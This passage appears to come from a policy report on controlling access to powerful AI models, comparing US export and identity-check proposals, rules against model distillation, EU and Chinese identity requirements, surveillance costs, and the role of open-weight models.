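The Commerce Department's proposal covered services on which customers run their own software, so it probably excluded customers who only send prompts to a model. Its requirement to report when foreigners trained powerful AI models rested on an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order he signed in 2021, so Commerce could still finish them. The House Select Committee on China has since argued that the US makes too little use of China's dependence on foreign cloud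 computing, which is the strongest case for finishing the checks.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the argument over exports. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud. The Commerce Department would still have to place a model under export controls before the law could apply to it, and the provider would still have to find out who was using the model.

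The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously supported the bill on model extraction, according to Michigan Public (2026). The bill targets actors who extract "key technical features" of closed American models. The law would have to define extraction carefully, because distillation is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI has offered business customers tools for distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told SecurityWeek that unauthorised cases would be hard to pick out.

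The bill came in the same week as Kratsios's White House memo. The State Department also told its embassies to raise the issue and complained formally to Beijing. A Lawfare newsletter compared these steps to the ineffective American response to two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. The clearest result so far is September's joint advisory, which gives providers practical advice on finding and handling distillation that they are not required to follow.

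### Europe and China

The EU regulates model developers more than their customers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require developers to verify users. An accompanying voluntary code mentions restricting API access to vetted users, but only as one possible precaution.

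EU law also requires large online marketplaces to collect identification and payment details from businesses that sell to European consumers, which makes it harder to advertise resold access anonymously. EU data protection law limits providers to the personal data they need, so collecting every customer's passport in case it proves useful would be hard to justify.

EU countries must also offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet can prove a single fact, such as nationality, without showing a whole identity document. It would have been little help to Anthropic in June, because it can't show who is American.

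China's requirements are much stricter. Rules in force since January 2023 require services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video to verify users' real identities through a phone number, identity card or business registration. Users who don't comply cannot publish through the service. Phone companies must register numbers to named people, so the authorities can trace even a text-message code to a person. Since July 2025, people have also been able to use a state-issued online credential, which hides their details from the company but not from the state.

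Real-name registration doesn't stop people from lending accounts. When China restricted how long children could play online games, some of them rented adults' accounts, and in 2021 the games company Tencent took action against more than 20 account-trading platforms. Registration does make lending riskier, because the police know whose name is on the account. It has little effect on Chinese users of Claude, who use accounts opened abroad.

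### Cost and surveillance

Large companies can afford identity checks more easily than small ones. A provider with millions of customers can spread the cost of a verification system across them, while a startup may have to pay a contractor for every check. Customers also face costs, as Greenberg Traurig's advice on foreign staff shows. A rule could exempt small providers, but operators of false accounts would then have a reason to use those providers.

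Exempting small customers has the same weakness as usage caps, because an operator can spread its requests over enough accounts to keep each below the threshold. To prevent this, a provider would have to add up usage across accounts it believed were linked, and the law would have to specify how sure the provider must be of the link.

Critics of identity checks warn that a government could use records of named people's questions to find critics, patients or journalists' sources. Identity documents could also be stolen. Supporters reply that banks already identify their customers and that the police usually need a court order to see the records. But a bank statement reveals much less than a year of conversations with a chatbot. A safer law would require checks only for the most dangerous capabilities, let customers prove a single fact where possible, and forbid providers to keep documents longer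 than they need them. The June order could not easily have met these conditions, because it covered everyone who used a general-purpose product.

### Models that need no account

People can avoid a provider's checks by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Many already do so for ordinary reasons. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that major American companies choose Chinese models partly because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to a provider. If checks make access to hosted models slower or more intrusive, more customers will probably switch to open-weight ones.

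The Fable dispute somewhat supported this objection. The models that reproduced Fable's results in Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. An attacker who wanted only that level of help did not need a Claude account, whether genuine or fake.

Supporters of account checks can reply that the strongest models are still available only from their providers. If open models reach the same level after six months, a check can give defenders up to six months to repair their systems. This time is useful in computer security, where defenders can fix many flaws in days. A person also needs expensive hardware to run the largest open models, though a company can rent it.

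*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who compared the June order to the 1990s restrictions on encryption software, which largely failed. The comparison works better for open models, because people can copy open weights as freely as they copied encryption programs, whereas Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable worldwide in one evening.

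If Chinese developers improve open models by distilling Claude, better account checks would also slow those models' progress. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the US can win the contest over distillation. Even partial success would lengthen the time a hosted model has no open equivalent, but nobody has measured by how much.

Governments could try to restrict the open models themselves. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that the White House began to consider banning businesses from using Chinese models after the release of Kimi K3. Large American companies would probably obey a ban, because they are audited and have government contracts to protect. But it would be nearly impossible to enforce against someone who already has the model files, and it would not bind companies in other countries. It would also take cheap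 models away from the firms least able to pay for Claude or GPT, while the criminals and foreign laboratories that worry governments most could keep using them.
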